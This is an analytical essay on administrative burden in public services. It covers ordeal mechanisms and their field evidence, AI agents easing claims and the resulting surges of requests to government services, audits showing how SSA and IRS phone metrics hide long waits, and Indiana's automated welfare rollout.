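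In one example, a high earner makes 2 for each unit of effort and a low earner makes 1. Each person's utility is ln(consumption) + ln(10 − effort). The government wants to tax the high earner and pay the low earner, but it can see only income, so the high earner could work less and collect the payment himself. If the low earner chooses freely how much to work, she earns 4.375, and the largest payment that doesn't tempt the high earner is 1.25. If the government pays only people who earn 3.6 or less, the high earner would have to give up more income to qualify, so the payment can rise to 1.575. The low earner has to work less than she would like, but the larger payment more than makes up for this, and her utility rises from 3.454 to 3.500. The high earner's utility falls by less than hers rises.

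An ordeal is the extreme form of hassle, a burden that people must bear to qualify and that benefits nobody in itself. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling in health care as examples. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's illustration, one applicant would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another would gain 10. If a wait reduces each applicant's well-being by 11 units, the first still gains 89 overall, but the second no longer applies.

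The wait leaves the two applicants with 89 units between them instead of 110. To make up for that loss, the program has to do at least 21 units of good with the money it saved by turning the second applicant away. It can easily do this if another person in great need is waiting for help, but it cannot if the money goes unspent.

The result also depends on the wait being about equally burdensome for both people. Suppose the first applicant has chronic pain and may lose her job if she misses a shift, so the burden of waiting is 120 for her. The second is healthy and has the day free, so his burden is 5. He applies for a benefit worth 10 to him, while she gives up one worth 100 to her, so the wait screens out the person the benefit would help more.

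Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that a restriction must burden impostors much more than the people it is meant to help. They discuss a girl with viral encephalitis whom Medicaid would cover only if she stayed in hospital, although she preferred to be at home and home care cost less. President Reagan had the rule waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the rule might still be efficient on average, since most people with great medical need would want to be in hospital anyway. In *Strategic Sorting*, Zeckhauser later extended the argument to waiting times and other ordeals in health care, which can discourage wasteful use of subsidized treatment without quotas or prices. But illness often makes waiting harder, so the people with the most to gain from treatment may also find the ordeal hardest.

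### Field tests in Indonesia and the United States

The strongest evidence for using a small ordeal to screen applicants comes from an Indonesian cash program for roughly the poorest 5 percent of households. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Targeting*, worked with the government to randomize how 400 villages enrolled people. In half, officials followed the usual procedure of listing households that might qualify, interviewing them at home about their assets, and automatically enrolling those who passed. In the other half, anyone who wanted the benefit had to travel to a registration site, queue and take the same asset test. Officials then visited most of those who passed to check their answers. Applying cost the average household about $1.70 in travel and lost earnings, for a benefit that averaged $130 a year for six years.

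Poorer households were much more likely to apply. At the 5th percentile of consumption 61 percent applied, compared with 39 percent in the middle and 10 percent at the 95th percentile. Where households had to apply, recipients consumed 21 percent less than recipients in villages with automatic enrolment. That gap shrank to a statistically uncertain 11 percent when Alatas and colleagues compared villages within the same small areas, but it was 18 to 19 percent in a larger follow-up sample. Only 16 percent of the very poorest households received the benefit where they had to apply, but that was more than the 7 percent who received it where enrolment was automatic. The application requirement kept out better-off households and also let in more of the poor, probably because it gave people whom officials had overlooked a way to come forward.

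More hassle did not improve the selection of applicants. Alatas and colleagues also randomly varied the distance to the registration site. Moving it about 1.6 kilometres closer raised applications by 15 percent, with no detectable difference in the effect between rich and poor. Requiring husband and wife to apply together had no clear effect, perhaps because more than a quarter of applicants brought a letter excusing the absent spouse.

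Their explanation is that better-off households expected to fail the asset test, so even a little hassle kept them at home, and making the trip longer made little difference. In an earlier version of the study, *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (2013), they estimated that queues would have to triple, to nine hours or more, before the selection noticeably improved. When they tried very long waits in a pilot, the villagers gave each other appointment times.

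A longer trip can also be harder on the poor than on the rich. Alatas and colleagues point out that a rich applicant may take a bus while a poor one walks, so each extra kilometre takes the poor applicant longer. Losing a day's pay also hurts more in a household with little other money. Both effects run counter to the usual argument that queues deter the rich because an hour of their time is worth more.

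In the United States, Social Security field offices help people apply for disability benefits, though staff elsewhere make the medical decisions. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied 118 closures of these offices. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later, treating the timing of closures as effectively random. After a closure, applications fell by 10 percent and the number of people who eventually received benefits fell by 16 percent, and both effects lasted at least two years. The closures therefore deterred people the agency would have accepted more than people it would have refused.

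Applications fell by 5 percent among people whom the agency never accepts, but by 34 percent among those it typically refuses at first and accepts on appeal. They fell by 3 percent among people with the most severe conditions. They also fell by 14 percent among people who hadn't finished high school, compared with 5 percent among college graduates. If the ordeal had worked as Nichols and Zeckhauser hoped, applications would have fallen most among people with the weakest claims.

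Deshpande and Li attribute 54 percent of the drop in applications to congestion at neighbouring offices and only 4 percent to longer drives, with other difficulties of switching offices making up the rest. At the nearest office still open, walk-in waits grew by about five minutes, and the number of applications that took more than 40 days to process rose by 70 percent. Congestion also affects people who apply by phone, so it is a risk for remote services such as Indiana's automated welfare system, which replaced local caseworkers with call centres.

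Deshpande and Li put the social costs of the closures at 5.4 times the benefits, but that ratio depends on who they assume should get help. If only people with the most severe conditions should, the benefits exceed the costs. They also describe an experiment by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo in which help with enrolling in food aid brought in people who were healthier and qualified for smaller payments than the average recipient. Hassle had been keeping out less needy people, much as the theory predicts, although some of those people were still entitled to the aid.

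The Indonesian and American results may differ because the two procedures required different things of applicants. In Indonesia, staff asked the questions and filled in the answers, and well-off people could guess that they would fail. A disability claim in the United States requires long forms and medical records, and someone with a moderately severe condition can't easily predict the decision. Hassle there selects for people who are good at paperwork or have help.

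### When an AI agent does the work

Ordeals and tiered refunds both rely on claimants finding the effort burdensome, and AI agents that act for users make it less so. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists ways agents can reduce each of the three costs of administrative burden. An agent can reduce learning costs by putting rules into plain language, checking them against a person's circumstances and watching for benefits she hasn't heard of. It can take on compliance costs by writing letters, filling in forms, collecting documents and tracking deadlines. It can also spare her some psychological costs by remembering the whole case, checking its progress and dealing with rejections.

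Such an agent would have helped Nadia with nearly everything except the trip to the payroll office. It could have worked out that the bonus had triggered the letter, repeated her explanation to the chatbot each time, and asked every morning whether her case had progressed.

People tend to apply when they expect the gain to be worth the effort, so making applications easier brings in claims that weren't worth making before. Schmitz and colleagues note that reports rose by 33 percent when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services. Agents may also increase the gain from applying, for example by making sure a claim includes everything relevant. Companies that pursue claims for a share of the payout have a further incentive to automate. Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for a surge like this that strains a service.

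Many of the new claims will be valid, because part of any surge comes from entitled people whom hassle had kept from claiming. Some budgets depend on these people not claiming. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for instance, bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past.

Schmitz and colleagues used language models to search 12 countries for signs that flooding is already happening, and a human reviewer checked the results. They kept 84 cases from 2,288 candidate services. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other reputable source that blamed AI for the change. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84. Some German social courts, for example, largely attribute a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

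In 87 percent of the cases, people used a language model to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Agents that navigate websites on their own did not appear in the data, but they may be harder to spot because a short online form looks the same whoever fills it in. The strain on services has been moderate so far.

This evidence makes it likely that AI has increased the number or length of requests to at least some services, but it can't show by how much. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal or statistical claims. Only 25 of the cases have figures on volume over time, and in some of those, volume began rising before ChatGPT existed. The method also depends on officials' beliefs about the letters they receive, which may be wrong.

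Governments have responded in just over half of the cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases and added hurdles in 14. Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block submissions to a public consultation, and Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether any of these responses worked.

They base their forecast mostly on theory and on earlier surges in demand. They expect the greatest near-term risk in services that pay users well and have relied on complexity to limit demand, such as tax returns and court claims. They also think governments may resort to fees, in-person appointments and closed online channels, because these are quick to introduce, whereas redesigning a service can take years. Such hurdles deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most.

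Unequal access to agents could defeat the screening in Nichols and Zeckhauser's example of two applicants. Suppose the man who would gain 10 from the benefit has an agent that does nine tenths of the work, and the woman who would gain 100 has none. A wait that would be a burden of 11 without an agent is a burden of 1.1 for him, so he applies. To keep him out, the provider has to make the procedure so laborious that the burden without an agent exceeds 100, and then she gives up too.

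A provider can choose a hurdle that agents can't clear for applicants, such as an in-person appointment. The people it is meant to screen out then face the full hassle again, but so do the people it is meant to let through, and they may be the ones who can't get time off.

Firms face the same problem with refunds. If an agent reduces the cost of reaching a manager from $30 to $3, the refunds avoided in the earlier example fall from $450 to $4.50. The firm could accept this and pay valid claims. It could also require customers to make the call themselves, which would restore the old saving but put the hassle back on everyone who has to call.

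### A test for justified hassle

A provider that wants to defend a hurdle should be able to say what it screens for, whom it deters, and why no easier check would do. The hurdle has to screen for something that bears on whether a person ought to get the service, such as a false claim, ineligibility, or, if the program is allowed to ration by need, low need. The $20 limit on refunds fails this test because most of what it screens out is valid claims for modest sums. A wait that sorts by need is equally hard to defend when everyone below a certain income is legally entitled to a benefit, since it keeps some of them from getting it.

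Ordinary records leave out people who gave up, so they can't show whom a hurdle deters. Deshpande and Li address this by comparing applications with approvals. If approvals fall by a larger percentage than applications after a provider adds a hurdle, the hurdle is keeping out people with good claims. This comparison relies on approvals to identify good claims, so it would mislead a provider that often refuses valid ones. A more direct method is to remove the hurdle for some users at random and see who applies.

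Finding a cheaper way to screen applicants requires counting the costs to both households and the provider. In Indonesia, applying cost households in the 200 villages about $70,000 in total, and 87 percent of that fell on people who received nothing. Home interviews under the usual procedure cost households about $9,000. Including administration, the application system cost around $240,000 and the usual one $120,000, partly because the usual one already ran on a national scale. The extra money helped a program paying out $1.2 million a year reach clearly poorer people. Alatas and colleagues estimate that interviewing every household would have cost more overall and enrolled almost twice as many ineligible ones. Requiring an application was therefore reasonable there, but putting the registration site farther away was not, since it cost applicants more without improving selection.

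Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems for services where agencies fear a flood of requests. These systems let an agency limit how often each person files and fill in information it already has about them. An identity check can itself keep people out, so it has to pass the same test.

Nadia spent four unpaid hours getting a letter from her employer about whether her bonus was part of her regular wage. The question was legitimate, but the agency already had access to payroll data, and the records for the months before and after the bonus would probably have shown a single higher payment.

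## What audits of US government phone lines found behind the published averages

Government phone lines record in detail how long people wait, and in the United States independent auditors can examine those records. The best-documented cases are the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, and the IRS, which collects federal taxes. Both agencies have published flattering averages. Critics object mostly to what those averages leave out rather than to how they were calculated.

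### How a two-hour wait becomes zero

In the summer of 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and SSA commissioner Frank Bisignano disagreed about how long people were waiting on the agency's national phone line, and they agreed to an independent review. The resulting audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), covered October 2024 through September 2025.

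The agency's main measure is the average speed of answer, the mean hold time it records before an employee answers. The clock starts when a caller asks for an employee. If the expected wait is over five minutes, the system offers to call her back. If she declines, the clock runs until someone picks up. If she accepts the first offer, the agency records a wait of zero. If she holds for 20 minutes and accepts a later offer, it records 20 minutes. In both cases, it leaves out the time she then waits for the call.

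Suppose four people reach an employee. One holds for an hour. The other three immediately accept a callback, and the agency calls them two hours later. The average speed of answer is 15 minutes, even though everyone waited at least an hour.

The real figures are close to this example. SSA employees spoke to about 33 million callers that year. Of these, 9.3 million held the line and 23.8 million received a callback, for which they waited an average of 108.6 minutes. The average speed of answer was 15 minutes.

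About 25 million more calls ended without any service, and their waits aren't included in the average. The agency classifies most of them as "abandoned in queue", a category that includes callers who hung up, callers who missed the system's three attempts to call them back, and callers still waiting for a callback when the working day ended. The agency cancels those outstanding callbacks instead of moving them to the next morning, so a caller who never stopped waiting can be recorded as having abandoned the call. The remaining callers heard a message to try again later because every queue was full. The rate of these busy messages reached 29.4 percent in March 2025.

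An average wait time that leaves out abandoned calls can look best when service is bad. Suppose five callers get through after 10 minutes and another five would get through after 60. If everyone stays on the line, the average is 35 minutes, but if the second five give up after half an hour, the average drops to 10 minutes. People who abandoned a call in the SSA's queue had waited an average of 26 minutes in October 2024 and 38 minutes in March 2025.

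### How much a callback wait should count

One can recompute the SSA's average with callback waits included, but this requires the mean time on hold for the 9.3 million who held. The audit describes that figure month by month, and Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* gives 59 minutes for the year. The result depends on how much a minute spent waiting for a callback should count compared with a minute on hold:

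| Weight on a minute of callback waiting | Average wait for callers who reached an employee |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 minutes |
| 0.1 | 24 minutes |
| 0.25 | 36 minutes |
| 0.5 | 56 minutes |
| 1 | 95 minutes |

The top row should roughly match the agency's own average but comes out slightly high, probably because Nextgov averaged the twelve months without accounting for some being busier than others. Its average speed of answer, 15.9 minutes, matches a plain mean of the audit's monthly values, whereas the audit gives 15 for the year. Working backward from 15 gives a mean hold time of about 53 minutes. That changes the bottom row only from 95 to 93, so the uncertainty about hold time hardly matters, and the result depends almost entirely on the weight.

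There is some case for giving callback waiting a weight of zero. Someone waiting for a callback can cook, work or collect a child from school, while someone on hold has to listen to the line. Callers also seem to prefer callbacks, since 72 percent of those who reached an employee did so through one. But their choice shows only that they expected a minute of waiting for a callback to be less unpleasant than a minute on hold, not that they expected it to be no burden at all.

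When callers chose between holding and a callback, the system told them the expected wait on hold, but the SSA Office of the Inspector General found that it gave no estimate for the callback. Without an estimate, people can't plan around a 109-minute delay. They have to carry the phone everywhere and answer every unfamiliar number, and the call might not come that day. For a warehouse worker who has to keep his phone in a locker, a callback could be worse than holding during a lunch break. So there probably isn't one right weight for time spent waiting for a callback. A quarter seems a defensible guess for someone at home with a free afternoon, and even that gives an average wait more than twice the published one.

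The agency can fairly reply that the trend doesn't depend on the weight. Between January and September 2025, the average speed of answer fell from 30 minutes to 7, the mean time on hold from an hour and 40 minutes to 19 minutes, and the mean wait for a callback from two hours and 32 minutes to about an hour. Abandoned calls fell from 3.4 million a month to 911,000. January was unusually bad because a new law affecting more than 3.2 million beneficiaries had brought a surge of calls. But measured from October, before the surge, the time on hold still fell by more than 60 percent and the callback wait by more than 40 percent. A rough recomputation from the monthly figures, with callback waits counted in full, gives an average of about 137 minutes in January and 46 in September. Service got much better by all of these measures, though most callers in September still waited far longer than 7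 minutes.

The auditors recalculated the published figures and found them accurate. The Social Security Administration's news release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, announced that the "average wait time" had fallen to 7 minutes in September. That wording is wrong, or at least very misleading. The 7-minute figure was accurate as the average speed of answer, but callers who held waited 19 minutes on average.

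### Who served the additional callers

According to the audit, the SSA served 68 million callers, 65 percent more than the year before. Automation accounts for all of that growth. Automated calls rose from roughly 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million, which adds about 31 million over a year, while the total rose by only about 27 million. Employees therefore seem to have served around 4 million fewer callers. This is an inference from rounded figures, and the earlier year's data come from a different phone system, which the auditors didn't check.

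Until April 2025 the agency also counted each automated response as a call, so if someone asked about a replacement card and then about office hours, that counted as two calls. The total for automation and the 65 percent figure may therefore be somewhat too high.

Some of this automation surely helped. Callers can confirm a benefit, check the status of a claim or order a replacement Medicare card at any hour without waiting for an employee, and a chatbot answers 74 common questions. But the agency has little idea how often the automated answer was enough. Only callers who speak to an employee can take its survey, in which 87 percent of respondents said the first contact had resolved their issue. The agency collects comments on automated service through its website, where they are mixed with comments on other subjects.

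As with the containment rate, the SSA can count a widow as served if she hears a general answer about survivor benefits that doesn't fit her case and hangs up. If she reaches an employee the next day, the agency can count her as served again. The SSA separately counts people who leave the automated menu without giving a response or completing a task, and there were 3.8 million from May to September 2025. That count doesn't include people who got the wrong answer.

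Staff from outside the phone service also helped reduce waiting times. The number of employees available for the national line fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 by June. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the phones, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within the month. Those employees don't see visitors on the days they take calls. If field-office queues grew as a result, the agency would have moved the waiting from the phones to the offices. The auditors did not examine whether this happened. The SSA reports that it found no major problems, and its news release puts the average wait for field-office visitors almost 30 percent lower than the year before.

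Over the same months, the SSA stopped publishing the waits that its main average omits. In March 2025 its website showed 13 new measures, including the average time on hold and the average wait for a callback. In April and June it showed live figures for both waits. In July the agency removed everything except the average speed of answer, the amount of automation, the total served and the share of calls answered within given intervals. Nextgov reported that Bisignano told lawmakers the aim was to avoid discouraging people from calling.

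That reason reflects a real concern, because a person who reads that the wait is two hours may never call about money she is owed. But she could also use the wait time to choose a quieter day to call or to try the website first. A live figure for callbacks was the nearest thing she had to an estimate, and without it she can only find out how long the wait is by waiting.

### The tax agency's 73 percent

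The IRS long preferred a percentage to an average. Its Level of Service was supposed to show how often a caller who wants an employee reaches one. In the 2026 filing season, from January to mid-April, it stood at 73 percent. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Review of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026), by an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers and reports to Congress, sets that number beside others:

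| January to mid-April 2026 | 30 main lines | All of about 100 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 32.8 million | 48.1 million |
| Calls that employees answered | 6.9 million | 9.9 million |
| Employee-answered calls as a share of all calls | 21% | 21% |
| Level of Service | 73% | 56% |
| Average time on hold | 8 minutes | 14 minutes |

Both percentages for the main lines start from the same 6.9 million answered calls but divide them by different totals. The 73 percent figure implies a total of about 9.5 million calls, which leaves out some 23 million of the calls those lines received. The measure excludes callers whom the system sent to an automated response and callers who hung up before joining a queue. It also excludes the other 70 or so lines.

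Both percentages can mislead. Counting every call that didn't reach an employee as a failure is too harsh, because some callers only want a recorded answer. But excluding callers who never reached the queue makes sense only if they didn't want to be in it, and the IRS's own voicebot records make this hard to believe. Voicebots, which are automated agents that talk with callers, took 27.6 million calls in the season, and the IRS considered only 17 percent of these completed. About 14 percent of the callers disconnected and 46 percent transferred to an employee. That would be 12.7 million transfers, yet employees answered only 9.9 million calls on all lines together. Either many transferred callers entered a queue but never spoke to an employee, or the voicebot figures count some callers more than once.

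Leaving whole lines out of the 73 percent matters most to people in trouble. When the IRS suspects that an identity thief filed a tax return, it freezes the refund and writes to the taxpayer asking her to confirm her identity, in many cases by phone. The line for this, which is excluded, received 2.4 million calls in the season. Employees answered 19 percent of them, after an average hold of 20 minutes. The busiest line of all, also excluded, was for people who can't pay their tax bill and want to arrange instalments. Employees answered 31 percent of its calls, after an average hold of 45 minutes.

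Reporting results for the filing season also makes IRS phone service look better than it is over the full year. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined the 2024 figures in *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025). The IRS had reported a Level of Service of 88 percent for the 2024 filing season, and its commissioner repeated that figure to the Senate. On the same main lines, the Level of Service was 65 percent over the full year and 48 percent in June, when many people are responding to notices about the returns they filed in spring.

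The IRS also counts each transfer as a new call when it calculates its average wait. If a taxpayer waits ten minutes for each of three employees, she has waited half an hour, but the IRS records three ten-minute waits. In the 2024 fiscal year, employees transferred about a third of calls without resolving them. Some transfers are useful, such as those to an interpreter, but callers wait just as long for them.

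TIGTA recommended that the IRS publicize figures for all its staffed lines throughout the year. The IRS refused, arguing that waits for over a hundred lines would confuse the public, that keeping them current would be a burden, and that Level of Service doesn't provide information about what callers experience. The last argument is odd, because the agency had been using Level of Service to report its success. The first has some merit, because few people would read a table of a hundred waiting times. But a taxpayer with a frozen refund needs only the wait for the number she has to call, and the IRS could print that on the letter it sends her.

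### A million hours of waiting for the phone to ring

The misleading percentage did more harm because the IRS also staffed its offices to reach it. The target for the main lines was 85 percent, and the employees who answer those lines also process letters and amended returns. To hit the target, managers kept a great many of them on the phones. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026), employees spent over a million hours a year waiting for calls as a result, while paperwork piled up.

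Some idle time is unavoidable on any line that answers quickly, because calls come in bunches, but a million idle hours is the working year of about 500 people. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, the measured task drew effort away from an unmeasured one, and here much of that effort produced nothing. Meanwhile, callers to the IRS's specialized lines went unanswered. The National Taxpayers Union's *Grading the IRS 2025–2026*, drawing on the IRS's advisory council, points out that employees sat idle on the line that counted toward the published figure. In the 2025 season, the published figure was 87 percent, while the identity-check line had a Level of Service of 29 percent.

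For 2026 the IRS lowered its target to 70 percent. Erin Collins, the head of the advocate's office, had recommended a modest reduction so that employees would have time to handle the mail. TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) attributes the lower target to a staff shortage, reporting that the department running the main lines had brought in only 2,300 of the 3,500 new employees it had approval to hire.

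The change raised the average hold on the main lines from 3 minutes to 8, a figure that GAO, the audit office of Congress, also reports, and employees answered about 2 million fewer calls. The benefit to people who had written letters is less clear. The department's backlog of correspondence shrank from 3.4 million items to 2.9 million, and the overdue share fell from 67 to 63 percent. These are small improvements, but Collins credits the decision with benefits for many taxpayers. She may be right, because fewer staff and a new tax law could have made the backlog much worse.

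The IRS's 85 percent target partly shifted service from people who wrote to the agency to people who phoned, and it left out callers on the worst lines. This suggests that a higher target does not always serve users better.

### New names for the measure

Bisignano, by then also chief executive of the IRS, announced in January 2026 that the agency would replace Level of Service with the average speed of answer, the share of callers who hang up, and "time spent on the line". Johnson and Holtzblatt, in *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?*, welcomed the idea but asked how the IRS would compute these measures. Given how the SSA had treated callbacks, it was reasonable to ask whether a caller who listens to a recording and then requests a person would count as waiting from the start of the call or from the request.

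On 26 January the IRS replaced Level of Service with an Assistor Service Rate for its main phone lines. TIGTA found only one difference between the two: the new rate includes questions answered by live chat. Chat was then open only to taxpayers abroad asking about amended returns and transcripts, so the two rates hardly differed, and both were 73 percent for the whole season.

TIGTA calculates an alternative measure, the "level of access". For the season up to the end of February, it added the 3.2 million calls that employees answered to the 1.9 million that automation answered, and divided the total by all 11.7 million attempts during opening hours. The result, 44 percent, is generous in one respect, because it counts every automated answer as a success. Employees answered 27 percent of attempts. The rise from 30 percent a year earlier doesn't show that access improved, because the earlier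 figure left out the services on the new voicebot system.

The IRS has also worked on a Customer Response Rate, which would cover paper as well as phones. According to the agency's replies in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the rate is the number of calls and chats it answers and paper cases it closes in a year, divided by the number of calls, chats and cases it receives. The IRS scheduled the measure to begin on 1 October 2026, pending approval by its leaders. Whether it began on time is unclear.

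Such a rate would remove the incentive for staff to leave letters unopened while they wait for calls, but combining calls and letters creates new ways to hide delays. If an office receives 10 million calls and answers 6 million, and receives 5 million letters and closes all of them, its rate is 73 percent even though it missed 4 million calls. A manager could raise a rate like this by closing easy letters while phone service gets worse. A closed case also counts the same however long it took. Victims of identity theft waited an average of about 600 days for the IRS to resolve their cases in early 2026, and each of those closures would improve the rate as much as one that took a week. The Taxpayer Advocate Service has a different objection. It wants the measure to include whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved, which it doesn't yet do.

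### After someone answers

Every measure of access counts an answered call as a success, so auditors have to listen to calls to learn what happens next. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) reviewed a random sample of 200 recordings from 3.8 million calls to five phone lines between February and May 2025. Employees were courteous in more than 96 percent of the sampled calls, and taxpayers got acceptable service in 148 of the 200.

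The other 52 calls had one or more of these problems:

| Problem | Instances |
|---|---|
| Call dropped, disconnected or never transferred as promised | 22 |
| Very long or repeated holds | 20 |
| Inaccurate information | 14 |
| Discourteous service, jargon or background noise | 7 |

Scaled up, this means about a million taxpayers got poor service after an employee answered, though the Level of Service counts them as successes. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from about half a million to 1.1 million for the main lines alone.

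Callers also wait when they are put on hold during a conversation, but the speed of answer leaves this time out because it only measures the wait until an employee first says hello. Callers who were put on hold at least once spent an average of more than nine minutes on hold during the call. At the time, the IRS was reporting a wait of about three minutes for its main lines. Employees used many of these holds to look something up, and the auditors objected to only 20 of the 106.

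The IRS doesn't know how many of its calls drop. In an earlier test, TIGTA had found that 128 of 831 calls did. IRS managers replied that they couldn't tell where dropped calls originate and so had no system to track them. The agency logs people who hang up while waiting, but once a conversation has begun, it can't reliably tell whether the taxpayer, the employee or the equipment ended it. Taxpayers whose calls drop can't report it in the IRS survey, because the survey comes at the end of the call. The Taxpayer Advocate Service suggested asking people at the start whether they would like a survey afterward, so that those whose calls dropped could still get one. It also recommended tracking the causes of disconnections, but the IRS did not adopt that recommendation.

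### What test calls add

TIGTA tested IRS phone lines by calling them. In tests it reported in November 2023, its callers waited on hold for more than 30 minutes on 21 lines without ever being connected. In a second round, reported in February 2025, callers waited 30 minutes or more on 18 lines, six of which had also failed in the first round.

The more famous test calls prompted the Social Security audit. Over six working days in June 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff called the SSA about once an hour and held for an employee instead of accepting a callback. Her office published a log of all 51 calls. An employee answered 19 of them, after an average of 102 minutes. The callers gave up on nine. According to the log, the SSA dropped the other 23, sometimes immediately and once after more than two hours.

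This was a political exercise by Warren's office, which was investigating an opponent's agency and slightly overstated the results. The office wrote in its summary that most calls ended with the SSA dropping a caller on hold, but the count was 23 of 51, or 45 percent. The sample was also small, and its calls were spread evenly over the day, unlike real ones. Most real callers who reached an employee had taken a callback, which Warren's staff refused to do.

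For that June, the audit gives an average hold of 64.5 minutes and an average speed of answer of 13.3 minutes. Still, the log shows that people who called the way Warren's staff did could not have expected a wait close to 13 minutes, and the auditors' records support this. They don't support her 102 minutes as a typical wait. If the 19 answered calls were a random sample, sampling error would put the true average between about 80 and 124 minutes. The audit's 64.5 minutes is below that range, so the difference probably reflects which days and hours the staff chose.

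The time of day made a large difference. None of the 22 calls that began at 2 p.m. or later reached an employee. These calls covered only six afternoons, and some callers who hung up after a long wait might have got through had they stayed. But a monthly average would hide such a pattern, which would be useful for callers to know. The log also records 23 dropped calls. It doesn't show whether the agency's equipment, the phone company or the Senate's own lines were at fault. There were enough cases to justify investigating, but the audit couldn't do so because the SSA has no data on dropped calls. The agency also doesn't track the median wait or keep the estimates it gives callers.

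### Calls are not people

All of these figures count calls, not people. Someone who has to call five times before an employee answers counts as five calls, one of them answered. If everyone had to call five times, employees would answer 20 percent of calls, but everyone would eventually get through. Critics who conclude from the IRS's 21 percent that four in five taxpayers never reached anyone are making the same mistake as an agency that treats 73 percent as the share of people it helped. Depending on how often people call back, 21 percent could mean that nearly everyone gets help after a week of calling, or that a fifth get help immediately and the rest never do.

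The audits also don't track whether callers' problems are eventually resolved. Older research by the Taxpayer Advocate Service found that almost 40 percent of callers felt one call hadn't fully resolved their problem. The SSA's survey had a much better figure, 87 percent, but it was open only to people who had reached an employee, and those who responded may differ from those who didn't.

Phone records leave out the calls people never make. In 2026 the IRS mostly stopped paying refunds by cheque and sent about 4 million notices to taxpayers whose bank details were missing or wrong. The notices directed them to an online account. Taxpayers could also call to request a waiver and get a paper cheque, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service found that the notice didn't mention this option or give the phone number. According to TIGTA, only about 14,000 taxpayers had obtained a waiver by phone by the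 end of March. The missing phone number could explain that low figure as easily as low demand for help by phone.

This gap in the records may matter most on the identity-check line. Between January and mid-April 2026, the IRS held about 2.6 million returns on suspicion of identity theft. It released 887,000 refunds after taxpayers proved who they were and another 269,000 based on its own records, and it confirmed theft in 59,000 cases. Of the remaining roughly 1.4 million returns, some belong to thieves who will never call and others to people whose letter had only just arrived. Some must belong to honest taxpayers who gave up after calling a line that answers 19 percent of the time, and the IRS cannot tell them apart from the thieves.

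## Records of automated decisions on welfare, debts and medical claims

Records of benefits, debts and medical claims show who got the money or treatment in the end. This makes them better evidence than phone logs, which don't show whether callers got what they were owed. Such records exist for Indiana's automated welfare system, Australia's Robodebt debt-recovery scheme, and US Medicare, where companies now use AI to help review requests for treatment.

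### From caseworkers to a queue in Indiana

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, described the state's welfare system as full of errors, fraud and poor service. The state then signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to process applications and renewals remotely for three programs: SNAP, which helps poor households buy food; TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children; and Medicaid. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, though the state kept the final say on who was eligible. The system used rule-based automation, with online forms, scanned documents and a computerized task list, rather than modern AI.

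The new system reached 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and 20 more in May 2008. The state had planned to cover all 92 counties, but it stopped the rollout in January 2009 because the system worked so badly, and it ended the contract that December. By then, 59 counties with 48 percent of the state's cases had the system.

Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used this accident to measure the system's effects. They compared enrolment in the two groups of counties before and after the change, leaving out the two most populous counties because no county in the other group resembled them. Food-aid enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for the previous 18 years, and would plausibly have continued to do so without the change. They also had records of nearly 3 million recipients, linked to tax data, so they could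 see when people joined or left each program and how poor they were.

Before the change, a family had a local caseworker who knew its file and guided it through the forms. Afterwards, each task went into a shared queue, and callers got a different operator every time. People had to resend documents that the old offices held only on paper, and one missing document could lead to a denial. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the notice that followed never specified the mistake, so the recipient had to work out what was wrong before correcting it. The call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. Wu and Meyer, citing a book by Virginia Eubanks, report that about 11,000 documents were unprocessed in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 had been lost by early 2009.

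Eubanks also found that workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended refusing an application early to make their own performance look more timely. The applicant could then reapply or appeal, either of which might take months. A hasty refusal closes a case just as an approval does, so processing times can improve while applicants have to start again.

A year after the system arrived, it had reduced enrolment by 15 percent in SNAP, 24 percent in TANF and 4 percent in Medicaid. The number of people joining fell by similar proportions in each program, but the number leaving differed, which Wu and Meyer attribute largely to the renewal rules. Medicaid recipients typically had to prove their eligibility again once a year and SNAP recipients every six to twelve months. TANF recipients had to do so every six months and also report every change in income. If the new system made an extra 5 percent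 of recipients fail at each renewal, a program with one renewal a year would lose 5 percent of its recipients and a program with two would lose almost 10 percent, not counting anyone who lost benefits over a report between renewals.

The system deterred new applicants who needed help less, much as the economists' case for ordeals predicts, but it removed enrolled people who needed help more. Those removed had lower incomes, less education, higher levels of disability and larger benefits per person. Wu and Meyer explain this with a model in which hassle screens out both the least needy, who are more common among first-time applicants, and the most needy, who are more common among people up for renewal. An agency that tests a new hurdle on applicants therefore can't assume it will work equally well on people who already depend on the benefit.

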